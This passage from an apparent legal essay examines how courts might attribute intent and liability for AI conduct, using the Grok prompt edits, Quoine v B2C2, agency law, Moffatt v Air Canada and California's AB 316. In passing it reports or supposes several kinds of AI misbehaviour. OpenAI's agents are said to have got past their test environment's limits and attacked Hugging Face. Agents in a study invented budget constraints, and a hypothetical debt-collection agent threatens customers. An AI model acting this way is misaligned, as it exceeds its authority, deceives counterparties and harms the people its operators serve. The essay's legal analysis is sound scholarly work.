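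List and Pettit use the *discursive dilemma* to show why we can't define a company's intention as whatever most of its decision-makers intend. Suppose three managers agree to add a line to a chatbot's prompt only if it would be safe and make replies livelier.

| | Livelier? | Safe? | Add the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
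| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Any rule for combining opinions will sometimes give incomplete or inconsistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives everyone equal weight and treats all propositions alike.

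A company that wants a coherent policy therefore has to relax one of these requirements. It could have the managers vote only on the two conditions and derive the conclusion from those votes. It would then add the line even though two of the three managers opposed it.

The company's policy is a better guide to what it will do next than the managers' private opinions are. By the standard of Dennett's intentional stance, this is a reason to attribute the intention to the company. A sceptic can reply that the table contains only three people following a rule, and no fourth party who wants anything. That is a good reason to doubt that companies have feelings, but List and Pettit's account doesn't require them to have any.

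American criminal law usually establishes a company's intent more directly, by *imputation*. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway's illegal rebates, federal courts have attributed an employee's crime, including the guilty state of mind, to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association. Although this violated company policy and his manager's instructions, an appeals court upheld the company's conviction. English law has traditionally been much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's own.

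Imputation requires at least one employee with the whole guilty state of mind. The *collective knowledge* doctrine covers cases where several employees each know part of what matters. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had made 31 withdrawals of more than $10,000 in cash, each time by presenting several smaller cheques together. The bank was legally required to report large cash withdrawals but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one understood the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction because companies divide up their work and could otherwise avoid knowledge by dividing that up too.

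Critics object that when two people each know one fact, it doesn't follow that anyone understands what the facts imply together. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that later readers had made too much of the bank's case, since there was evidence that its staff had deliberately ignored their duties. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, because the trial judge had let the jury combine different employees' innocent knowledge. Even in the bank's case, the court held that the jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, not from the combined knowledge of its staff.

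The critics are right about intent and recklessness, which require somebody to have connected the facts. The doctrine makes more sense when the law requires a company to gather certain facts and act on them, as it did with the bank.

### A rogue edit, a careless edit and an edit for tone

Whoever changed the prompt in May plainly intended Grok to talk about South Africa, though perhaps not in reply to unrelated questions, such as those about baseball. The word "unauthorized" doesn't settle whether xAI intended it too. Hilton's purchasing agent also acted without authorization, and Hilton was still convicted. Under the American rule, whether the employee's intent counts as xAI's would depend on whether the employee was trying to benefit the company. The February edit seems to meet that condition, if Babuschkin was right that the employee "thought it would help". Nobody outside xAI knows whether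 the May edit does, because the company gave neither a name nor a motive. If the employee wanted to embarrass xAI, a court shouldn't attribute the employee's intent to the company.

List and Pettit's account gives xAI a better defence. If a company forms its intentions through its procedures, then an edit that bypasses the review process isn't the company's decision. This defence depends on xAI really having made such decisions through that process. It would be weak if managers routinely skipped the review, and it wouldn't help if the person who made or ordered the edit was senior enough to decide company policy. Musk had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, which led to speculation that he was involved, but those claims aren't evidence that he had anything to do with the edit.

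The defence also gets weaker with repetition. By May, xAI knew from the February edit that one employee could put a political instruction into Grok's prompt and that users, not the company, would notice. That is a reasonable case for negligence, though it doesn't mean xAI intended the second edit.

If xAI's account is correct, the code change of 7 July was careless rather than rogue. An engineer presumably meant to update software, not to bring back old instructions. Suppose that this engineer knew the change would load an old file, a colleague knew what was in the file, and a third employee knew how Grok behaved when told to match a user's tone. Under the *Bank of New England* instruction, xAI knew all three things. But if the three employees never shared what they knew, nobody consciously took a risk, and calling the company reckless would be misleading. Its fault would be having no test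 to catch the problem before release. The same reasoning applies to what OpenAI's on-call staff and its leaders separately knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

"The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), by the corporate law scholar Mihailis Diamantis, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind. On that view, Grok's output might itself be evidence of what xAI thought. Grok 4 came close to adopting the company's opinions as its own. Willison (2025) reports xAI's mid-July explanation that when users asked the new model for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company. The output of a model that copies its owner's opinions may be some evidence of what the owner believes, but a model's praise of Hitler after a botched update is very weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes.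 Treating both outputs as the company's thoughts would obscure this difference, which an investigation is supposed to identify.

Whoever wrote the three old lines presumably meant to make Grok more engaging, not to have it praise Hitler. The published line about political incorrectness is similar, except that its author also wanted to change Grok's politics. Praise for Hitler wasn't a virtually certain result of either edit, so neither writer had oblique intent.

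The people who wrote Grok's instructions may have been reckless, depending on what they had seen. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Anyone who had worked on Grok's prompt since February should have known that. The best evidence would be xAI's reason for dropping the old lines. If it dropped them because they produced hateful posts, somebody there knew they could have that effect, but if it was only rewriting the prompt, the old lines suggest very little about what anyone knew.

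xAI's state of mind also changed during the day. It says that it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but 16 hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after that. During those hours, people at xAI knew what Grok was doing and could have switched it off. A few hours is a fairly short time to diagnose a fault, but disabling a bot doesn't require a diagnosis.

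### What courts and regulators have done

Authorities outside the United States mostly acted without deciding what xAI intended. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes how a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on 9 July 2025 for insulting Turkey's president, the country's founder and religious values. A court can block a post without deciding who intended it. Poland complained to the European Commission, arguing that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence" (quoted in Quartz). Swindle's *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025) reports that the Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week.

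The Commission's formal inquiry into Grok was still open in December 2026, and it centres on a later scandal, in which users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. If Vergnolle is right, the Commission can find a breach without working out who at xAI wanted what. (The €120 million fine that it imposed on X in late 2025 concerned other matters, including the blue checkmarks, as Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, explain.)

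Intent may matter more in France, where denying the Holocaust is a crime. Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 in an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualised images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor asked judges to formally investigate Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino, and three companies, X.AI Holdings, X Corp and xAI. French law makes a company answer for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. A prosecutor therefore has to find out how far up the company the decision went, because an edit by just any employee isn't enough.

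xAI has tried to move responsibility towards users. Musk's explanation of the Hitler posts was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. In July 2026, the company sued a user whom it accuses of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). A user who deliberately does this intends the result, much as the espionage group did with Claude. That doesn't excuse xAI if the safeguards were negligently weak.

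### Does Section 230 cover what Grok writes?

Most of what Grok posted in May and July was lawful in the United States, where the First Amendment protects even praise for Hitler. But suppose Grok had falsely accused a named teacher of abusing children. If a user had written the accusation, the teacher couldn't sue X, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

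On a plain reading of Section 230, xAI is at least partly responsible for creating a sentence that its model wrote under xAI's instructions. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. OpenAI won the *Walters* defamation case on grounds other than Section 230.

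The best argument for immunity is that a model only rearranges what other people have written. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an appeals court held Google immune for a search snippet that joined a man's name to words from an unrelated child indecency case. But every word in that snippet came from somebody else's page, whereas a language model usually composes new sentences and can make an accusation that nobody has made before.

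Immunity is more plausible when Grok repeats a user's accusation word for word. Under *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and repetition adds little. xAI's apology would weaken its claim to immunity if Grok had made the accusation more vicious because the company told it to match a thread's tone and be engaging. xAI would then have contributed to the harm even though a user started it.

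X Corp could also try to treat its sister company as the "other" provider. It would say that xAI wrote the post and X merely hosted it. This has some force, because the law treats companies in one group as separate persons. It would be much weaker if Grok is part of X's own service, as Vergnolle thinks it may be. And it would protect only X Corp, so the teacher could still sue xAI. (She might also sue over Grok as a defective product, a kind of claim that doesn't require intent.)

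### Secret steering as deception

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a different approach to edits like xAI's in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the proposal, a company is probably deceiving users if it steers its system's answers towards aims they don't expect and doesn't tell them. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to mislead.

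Ordinary mistakes caused by a model's technical limits aren't covered, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). So the company must still have steered the model on purpose, but its reasons don't matter. For Grok, the FTC would ask whether xAI gave it a hidden aim, not whether xAI wanted it to praise Hitler.

The February edit fits the proposal best. A user who asked who spreads the most misinformation on X would hardly expect the answer to leave out sources critical of X's owner. The May edit also fits, if a court attributes it to xAI. The "politically incorrect" line is a harder case because xAI had published it on a public site. But the site was for programmers, and Spencer Fane reads the proposal as requiring a clear and prominent notice, which must be more prominent the further the steering departs from what users expect. The old lines that came back by mistake may have done the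 most damage, but they would probably not count as steering.

The free speech objections to the FTC's policy are serious. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in public comments (2026) that a language model has no neutral state to depart from, because every stage of training involves choices about what to prefer. They compare the policy to an agency ordering newspapers to be accurate or print a warning label. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government may not correct the balance. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller concludes that the FTC is using "steering" to mean what the Court calls editing. His example is Truthly, a chatbot that openly has a Catholic outlook and also promises the truth.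 Even full disclosure might not satisfy the FTC, since users could find the two claims hard to reconcile.

In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that motives do matter, because an economic motive is one of the things that makes speech commercial, and the FTC has authority only over commercial speech. They also note that in 2004 the FTC refused to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news.

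The ACLU (2026) takes the more moderate position that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. That seems right, since an agent that transfers money isn't doing editorial work. But Grok's answers about politics are about as close to editorial content as a model's output gets, so the objections apply to them almost fully.

The proposal's origins are a further problem. It follows an order from President Trump, and the FTC (2026) offers Colorado's AI law as an example of pressure to alter a model's answers. The proposal's examples of improper aims include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices". Pushing Grok's answers to the right without telling users would fit the definition just as well. If the FTC pursued one kind of steering and ignored the other, it would be punishing a viewpoint.

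Companies that rely on the free speech argument weaken their defense under Section 230, which covers only other people's speech. Szóka and colleagues argue that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. If so, Grok's false accusation against the teacher is xAI's own speech. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly about recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It held that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's choice to show a child a dangerous video, because *Moody* treats a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. But a company can speak through a model without intending each sentence, just as a newspaper speaks through its columnists even when its editor is appalled by what one of them wrote.

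The FTC would have a stronger case when enforcing promises it can check without judging politics. Szóka and colleagues accept that it may act against false claims about a product when they are easy to verify. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. If a company publishes one prompt and knowingly runs another, the FTC can compare the two texts without deciding whether the model's answers were accurate.

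## B2C2 v Quoine: reading a program's intent from the people behind it

No person wrote the posts in which Grok praised Hitler, although engineers at xAI wrote its instructions. The programmer of an ordinary computer program decides in advance how it will respond, so a court can ask what the programmer was thinking. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over two programs that had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the normal price, around midnight and with no human watching.

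### How the trades happened

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, which means posting standing offers so that customers always have someone to trade with. Its market-making program based these offers on prices from other exchanges.

B2C2 was a trading firm that used the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its trading program, which calculated its own price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The program needed at least one price to start from, so Boonen gave it a fallback price for times when there were too few offers. The fallback price for selling ether was 10 bitcoin each, when the normal price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

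In April 2017, a series of accidents brought the fallback price into play:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped posting offers. The alert for this kind of failure was off.
2. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining offers.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few offers left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
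4. B2C2's program no longer had enough normal prices to work from, so it was offering ether at 10 bitcoin or slightly less. Soon this was the best price available.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the normal price. One of the two customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had spent about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine had told customers in its terms that a completed order was irreversible.

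### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, it can also do so if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Pulsar would never knowingly have paid 250 times the going rate. But only a program was trading for B2C2, so it was hard to see how B2C2 could have known about Pulsar's mistake.

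The trial judge and four of the five appeal judges looked at what Boonen knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority treated his knowledge as B2C2's. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the fallback price, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake.

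Boonen would have failed the test if he had known about the type of mistake, even if he hadn't foreseen this particular series of accidents. The majority also counted anything that he, or anyone else running the program, learned before the trades. Otherwise, someone could notice a mistake, leave the program running to exploit it, and claim they were innocent when they wrote the code.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had added the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set the fallback price very high, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever buy at that price, and hadn't considered in any detail how it might happen. The trial judge called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

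At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that the email showed he knew there had been a mistake. The majority answered that he wrote it after the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would be unlikely to have reacted this way.

Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. The majority also rejected the main version of the defence on a separate ground, that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. They examined Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that the mistake was about a term.

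### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a British judge sitting on the Singapore court, thought the majority's test was nearly impossible to fail. To fail it, Boonen would have had to foresee the accident, or believe that nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and B2C2's own email showed the answer. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or any outsider. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and their users haven't agreed to accept whatever the machines do when something has plainly gone wrong.

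The majority called this kind of hypothetical "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and hadn't negotiated a right to review the terms first.

The majority's test is better for finding out whether B2C2 set out to exploit anyone, and the evidence suggests that it didn't. Mance's test is more useful for deciding whether B2C2 should keep the money, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended at the time. If a bank credits a customer with a million pounds by mistake, the customer has done nothing wrong by receiving it but still has to give it back. The majority could fairly reply that B2C2, unlike the bank's customer, had a contract.

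### Why the rule strains for a language model

The majority's rule works because Boonen chose the price. An investigator can find the price in the code and ask him why he chose it. If he had written in a notebook that the price would catch people out when the exchange broke down, the case would probably have ended differently.

The furniture-shop agent's threat to tell a customer's employer about the customer's debt does not appear in any line of code. An investigator could question the developer, the owner and everyone else who edited the agent's files and find no one who had a reason to mention the employer.

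The court described Boonen's program as deterministic and noted that it couldn't develop its own responses to new conditions. The second point matters much more here. A language model can respond differently each time, but an engineer can, in principle, set one up to give the same answer whenever the input is the same. It would then be deterministic in the court's sense, and still nobody would have chosen the answer. If Boonen's program had picked a price at random between 9 and 11 bitcoin, he would still have been the right person to ask, even though the program wouldn't have been deterministic. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

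Parts of the rule still apply well to language models. The rule counts what the person running the program learns before the act, so if the shop owner has read threats in the outbox and left the agent running, her knowledge counts even though she wrote none of them. It also requires knowledge only of the type of mistake. By the same reasoning, if a firm knows its pricing agent tends to join cartels, that knowledge counts even if the firm doesn't know which competitor the agent will collude with.

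Mance's test is easier to apply because it doesn't require a programmer. We can ask what an honest owner would have thought if she had seen the threatening email. But Mance used his test to justify reversing a bargain, and a threat can't be reversed after the customer has read it.

### Agency law, one step at a time

The law has much older rules for people who act through a helper with a mind of his own. In the United States, lawyers usually look them up in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute. An agency relationship arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Suppose that a human employee, Sam, collects the furniture shop's debts.

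According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, Sam has *actual authority* to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the owner has conveyed to him, that she wants him to do it. For example, if she lets him offer 10 per cent off for quick payment, his offer binds her.

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who can't see Sam's instructions. The owner is bound if something she did leads a customer to reasonably believe that Sam has authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* contrasts two cases. In one from 2006, a man with an email address at a company's domain ordered old railcars, and his cheque for $115,757 bounced. The court held that the address alone didn't let him bind the company, since otherwise a night watchman with an address could bind it too. In the other, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had secretly told its agent to hire singers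 only on unusually poor terms. The agent offered them the normal terms, and the company had to honour those because the singers had no reason to suspect a limit.

*Scope of employment* makes an employer liable for wrongs, such as injuries and false statements, that an employee commits while doing assigned work, even if the employer was careful. It doesn't cover what lawyers call a "frolic", in which the employee goes off on business of his own. The owner is probably liable if Sam threatens a customer to get an invoice paid, but probably not if he threatens the same customer over a private quarrel. The answer depends partly on Sam's purpose, so anyone who applies the rule to an AI system has to ask again what the system was trying to do.

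*Imputation*, which can make a company guilty through an employee's intent, also applies to knowledge. A principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows if that knowledge matters to the agent's job. If a customer shows Sam proof of payment, the owner can't later claim she didn't know about it, even if Sam forgot to tell her. This rule doesn't apply when the agent is working against the principal, as Sam would be if he had pocketed the payment.

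### Why a program is a tool

None of these rules formally applies to software, because an agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe duties. Companies qualify, but DeMott explains that the law treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

This is harsh on users because they lose the frolic defence. DeMott notes that a program that malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, isn't like an employee who has gone off on his own. But it also helps users. The owner is liable for Sam's wrongs even if she did nothing wrong herself. Since a typewriter can't commit a wrong, a customer harmed by a program generally has to show that the owner was careless or that the program was defective.

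Treating the agent as a tool also makes it harder to impute knowledge to the owner. If the customer emails his proof of payment and only the AI agent processes it, no employee knows about it. The owner has received the message but doesn't know what it says, much as if it were in an unopened envelope on her desk. If she keeps demanding the money, her failure to read the message strongly suggests carelessness but does little to show dishonesty.

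An article in Communications of the ACM argues for treating sophisticated programs as legal agents, so that established rules would protect both users and the people who deal with them. That would close some of these gaps, but lawmakers could also close them by making operators liable as if the program were an employee, without giving it legal standing. Gervais and Nay point out that in several US states an AI system can already lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so it could be an agent, but if it had no money, its victims would be no better off.

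### Electronic agents and the Air Canada chatbot

Lawmakers found a simpler solution for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, the official commentary describes the program as its user's tool. Gervais and Nay explain that the user supplies the necessary intent by deciding to deploy it for transactions. In 2007, an English court similarly held that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued without their knowledge.

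Contract law can do this because private intentions have never mattered much in it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. A firm that uses a purchasing program similarly shows suppliers that it is willing to be bound by the program's orders. It doesn't show that it is willing to defraud them, so the rule can't establish an intent to harm.

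In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered a chatbot that had given a customer false information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in the chatbot's answer that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but couldn't get the refund.

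Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work.

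Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This required him to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, but not that anyone had meant to mislead. The finding was easy to make because the airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. OpenAI did much better in the *Walters* defamation case, where it had evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. So the Air Canada decision doesn't mean a company is automatically liable for every false statement its chatbot makes.

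### Intent as a way of allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay want courts to go further and sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They regard legal intent as a tool with several purposes. In contract law, it separates binding promises from other talk. In criminal law, it determines how much blame someone deserves, and in the law of compensation, it identifies conduct that justifies heavier liability. A court can therefore decide whether calling the machine's conduct intentional would serve one of these purposes without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

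Gervais and Nay distinguish three layers. *Status* is about whether an AI system is a legal person with rights, and they think it shouldn't be. *Attribution* is about whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional, and which human or company should answer for it. *Governance* covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. They argue that attributing intent to a machine doesn't make it a person in all but name, because a finding made for one area of law doesn't carry over to the others, and a human or company still bears the liability.

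They offer five factors for deciding when to attribute intent.

| Factor | What a court would consider | The furniture-shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far the system chose its own methods | It came up with the threat without instructions |
| Goal persistence | Whether it kept pursuing an aim and adapted to obstacles | It sent harsher reminders when polite ones failed |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design led people to trust it | Hardly relevant, since the customer didn't rely on it |
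| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain what it did | Serious, if nobody kept old versions of its files |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was risky or the people vulnerable | Debtors can be vulnerable to threats |

Only autonomy and persistence provide much evidence of what the system was aiming at. The other factors may be good reasons to hold somebody liable, but being unable to explain a system's behaviour doesn't make it more likely that the system aimed at harm. Gervais and Nay can accept this, since they say that their factors justify attribution and don't establish what is really in the machine. But if that is all the factors do, "responsible" would be clearer than "intentional".

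The word a court chooses has practical effects. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. If a court attributes an intentional threat to the shop owner, her insurer may refuse to pay, and the customer may end up with less money than if the court had called the owner careless. Intentional wrongs can also lead to punitive damages, which are hard to justify against someone who wanted no harm.

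Gervais and Nay compare AI systems with animals. The law makes the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous liable for its bites without attributing any intent to the dog. They think AI is different because people engineer it, so its conduct can be traced to the engineers' design choices. That is a good reason to examine those choices, but it doesn't show why a court also has to attribute an intention to the product.

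### Fifty attempts to build a server

Gervais and Nay wanted to show that AI agents behave in ways from which courts usually infer purpose, so they had an agent build a small web server with a login system. They ran fifty trials and sabotaged each one with some mix of missing software, denied file permissions, network conflicts and corrupted settings.

The agent never switched to a different goal. It hardly ever repeated a command that had failed, and it often referred to earlier failures when it changed its plan. It succeeded most often in the trials with all four kinds of sabotage, apparently because small repairs would not work and it had to start again with a new approach, sometimes in another programming language. In some trials where it gave up, it still produced a complete program that only the sabotage kept from running.

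The result is weaker than "zero goal drift" suggests. An agent that drifted in 5 per cent of trials would show no drift in fifty trials about one time in thirteen. The sabotage also blocked the agent's methods without offering it another goal, so the trials tested its persistence more than whether it would keep its goal over a competing one. And Claude Code, itself an AI agent, designed and ran the experiment and made the first assessment of the results, with little human direction.

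Even if the agent never drifts, its persistence is evidence only that it intends what it is pursuing, not that it intends harm. A burglar who tries three windows shows that he wants to get into the house, but not that he wants to hurt the person asleep upstairs. A series of increasingly harsh emails suggests that the shop's agent was trying to get the invoice paid. We need other evidence to tell whether it was using fear as a means or only matching the tone of other debt-collection letters.

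A better experiment would give the agent a harmful way to finish its task. The researchers could leave another user's password where the agent would find it, so that it could finish quickly by breaking into that user's account or slowly by honest means. If it broke in and wrote that it had no permission, that would be some evidence that it intended the break-in. OpenAI's agents provided such evidence when they attacked Hugging Face, though their persistence was the weakest part of it.

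Gervais and Nay's second experiment comes closer to harm. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. Some of this is ordinary haggling, which the law largely tolerates, but an invented cost can also be a fraudulent statement.

Both experiments are more useful for judging what the humans knew. A company that knows its agents keep trying new methods, and sometimes make things up, can't easily say that a false statement took it by surprise. But while an AI laboratory is likely to know about such findings, a furniture-shop owner probably doesn't, and research can't make her reckless if she has never come across it.

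### Too many people giving instructions

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that agency law fits AI poorly. A human agent normally acts for one principal, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. Agency law requires undivided loyalty, whereas a model has to balance instructions from all of these parties, because a model that obeyed only the user would also carry out illegal and harmful orders.

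The AI system can't be a *subagent* either, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. The paper's example is a fictional literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. A human subagent would be personally liable to the author and would have to put the author's interests above LitAI's. A program has no assets to pay with, and it generally follows LitAI's instructions when they conflict with the author's. The paper concludes that the provider, LitAI, has to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does.

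This is a good argument against calling the model an agent, but a less convincing one that agency law has nothing to offer, because courts have long dealt with workers who take instructions from more than one party. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane together with its driver, who then injured someone. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because, although the hirers could tell the driver what to lift, the authority still controlled how he worked the crane.

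The same test can help with AI agents. The furniture-shop owner decides which debts to collect, but her control over the method depends on the product. She has a good deal of control if she runs OpenClaw and can rewrite its persona file. If she subscribes to a service whose instructions she can't see, the provider has much more.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. An employer can only tell Sam not to offer more than 10 per cent off and hope that he obeys, but a billing system can reject any larger discount. They rely heavily on *APIs*, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, because the receiving program decides which requests to accept. For agents doing business, such technical limits are often better than a duty of obedience,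 but they work only if they are secure and cover the relevant harm. OpenAI's agents got past the limits on their test environment, and a filter for veiled threats is much harder to write than one for large discounts.

Desai and Riedl also think that computer scientists have neglected loyalty. A shopping agent might follow every instruction and still favour sellers who pay its provider a commission. Agency law has well-developed rules about such conflicts of interest, and engineers could use them when deciding how a model should behave.

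### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the owner tells the shop's agent to offer discounts of up to 10 per cent and never to threaten anyone. The agent offers one customer half off his £340 debt, and he accepts and pays the remaining £170. It also threatens another customer.

The discount is a fairly easy case. If we reason as Gervais and Nay do, the agent had no actual authority to offer it, but the customer could reasonably believe that a shop would settle an old debt for half. The offer came from the shop's accounts address in reply to his correspondence about the debt, so it probably binds the owner. We reach the same result if we regard the agent as a tool, because the message is then the owner's. If the offer had been 99 per cent off, the customer should have suspected a mistake, and a court could ask what he knew without having to ask what a programmer knew.

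The two views differ on who is liable for the threat. For Gervais and Nay, the owner is like Sam's employer. She is liable because the threat served the purpose she had assigned, and forbidding threats doesn't take them outside the scope of the job. If *Agents Aren't Agents* is right that the provider is the real agent, a subscription service is more like an outside debt-collection firm. A business generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's wrongs in the way it is for an employee's, so the customer would have to claim mainly against the provider.

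Whether the owner or the provider is liable should depend on how much control each had over the agent. An owner who set up the agent, wrote its persona and could read every draft should be liable to the customer as an employer would be. If she bought a closed service and used it as the provider recommended, the provider should bear most of the cost. In doubtful cases, it makes sense to let the customer claim against either of them and have them split the cost, since he can't see which instructions produced the threat. The provider's terms of service may cap what the owner can recover from it, so lawmakers who want the provider to bear the cost would have to limit such terms.

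On either view, the owner didn't intend the threat. Her instruction not to threaten anyone is little help against a claim for compensation on the employer model. But if a prosecutor charges her with an offence that requires purpose or knowledge, the instruction is good evidence that she had neither, unless she had already seen the agent ignore it.

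## California's AB 316: liability that does not wait for intent

If the furniture-shop owner's customer sued her in California over the threat, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had come up with it by itself. A state law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

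### What a defendant can still argue

AB 316 expressly allows other defences. The owner could offer evidence about *causation*, for example that the customer lost his job for an unrelated reason. She could argue that the threat wasn't *foreseeable*. She could also point to the *comparative fault* of someone else, such as a developer that knew its model made threats and didn't warn her. Presumably she couldn't assign a share of the fault to the agent, since that would amount to the defence the law forbids.

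The bill's opponents, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about what an AI system did. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

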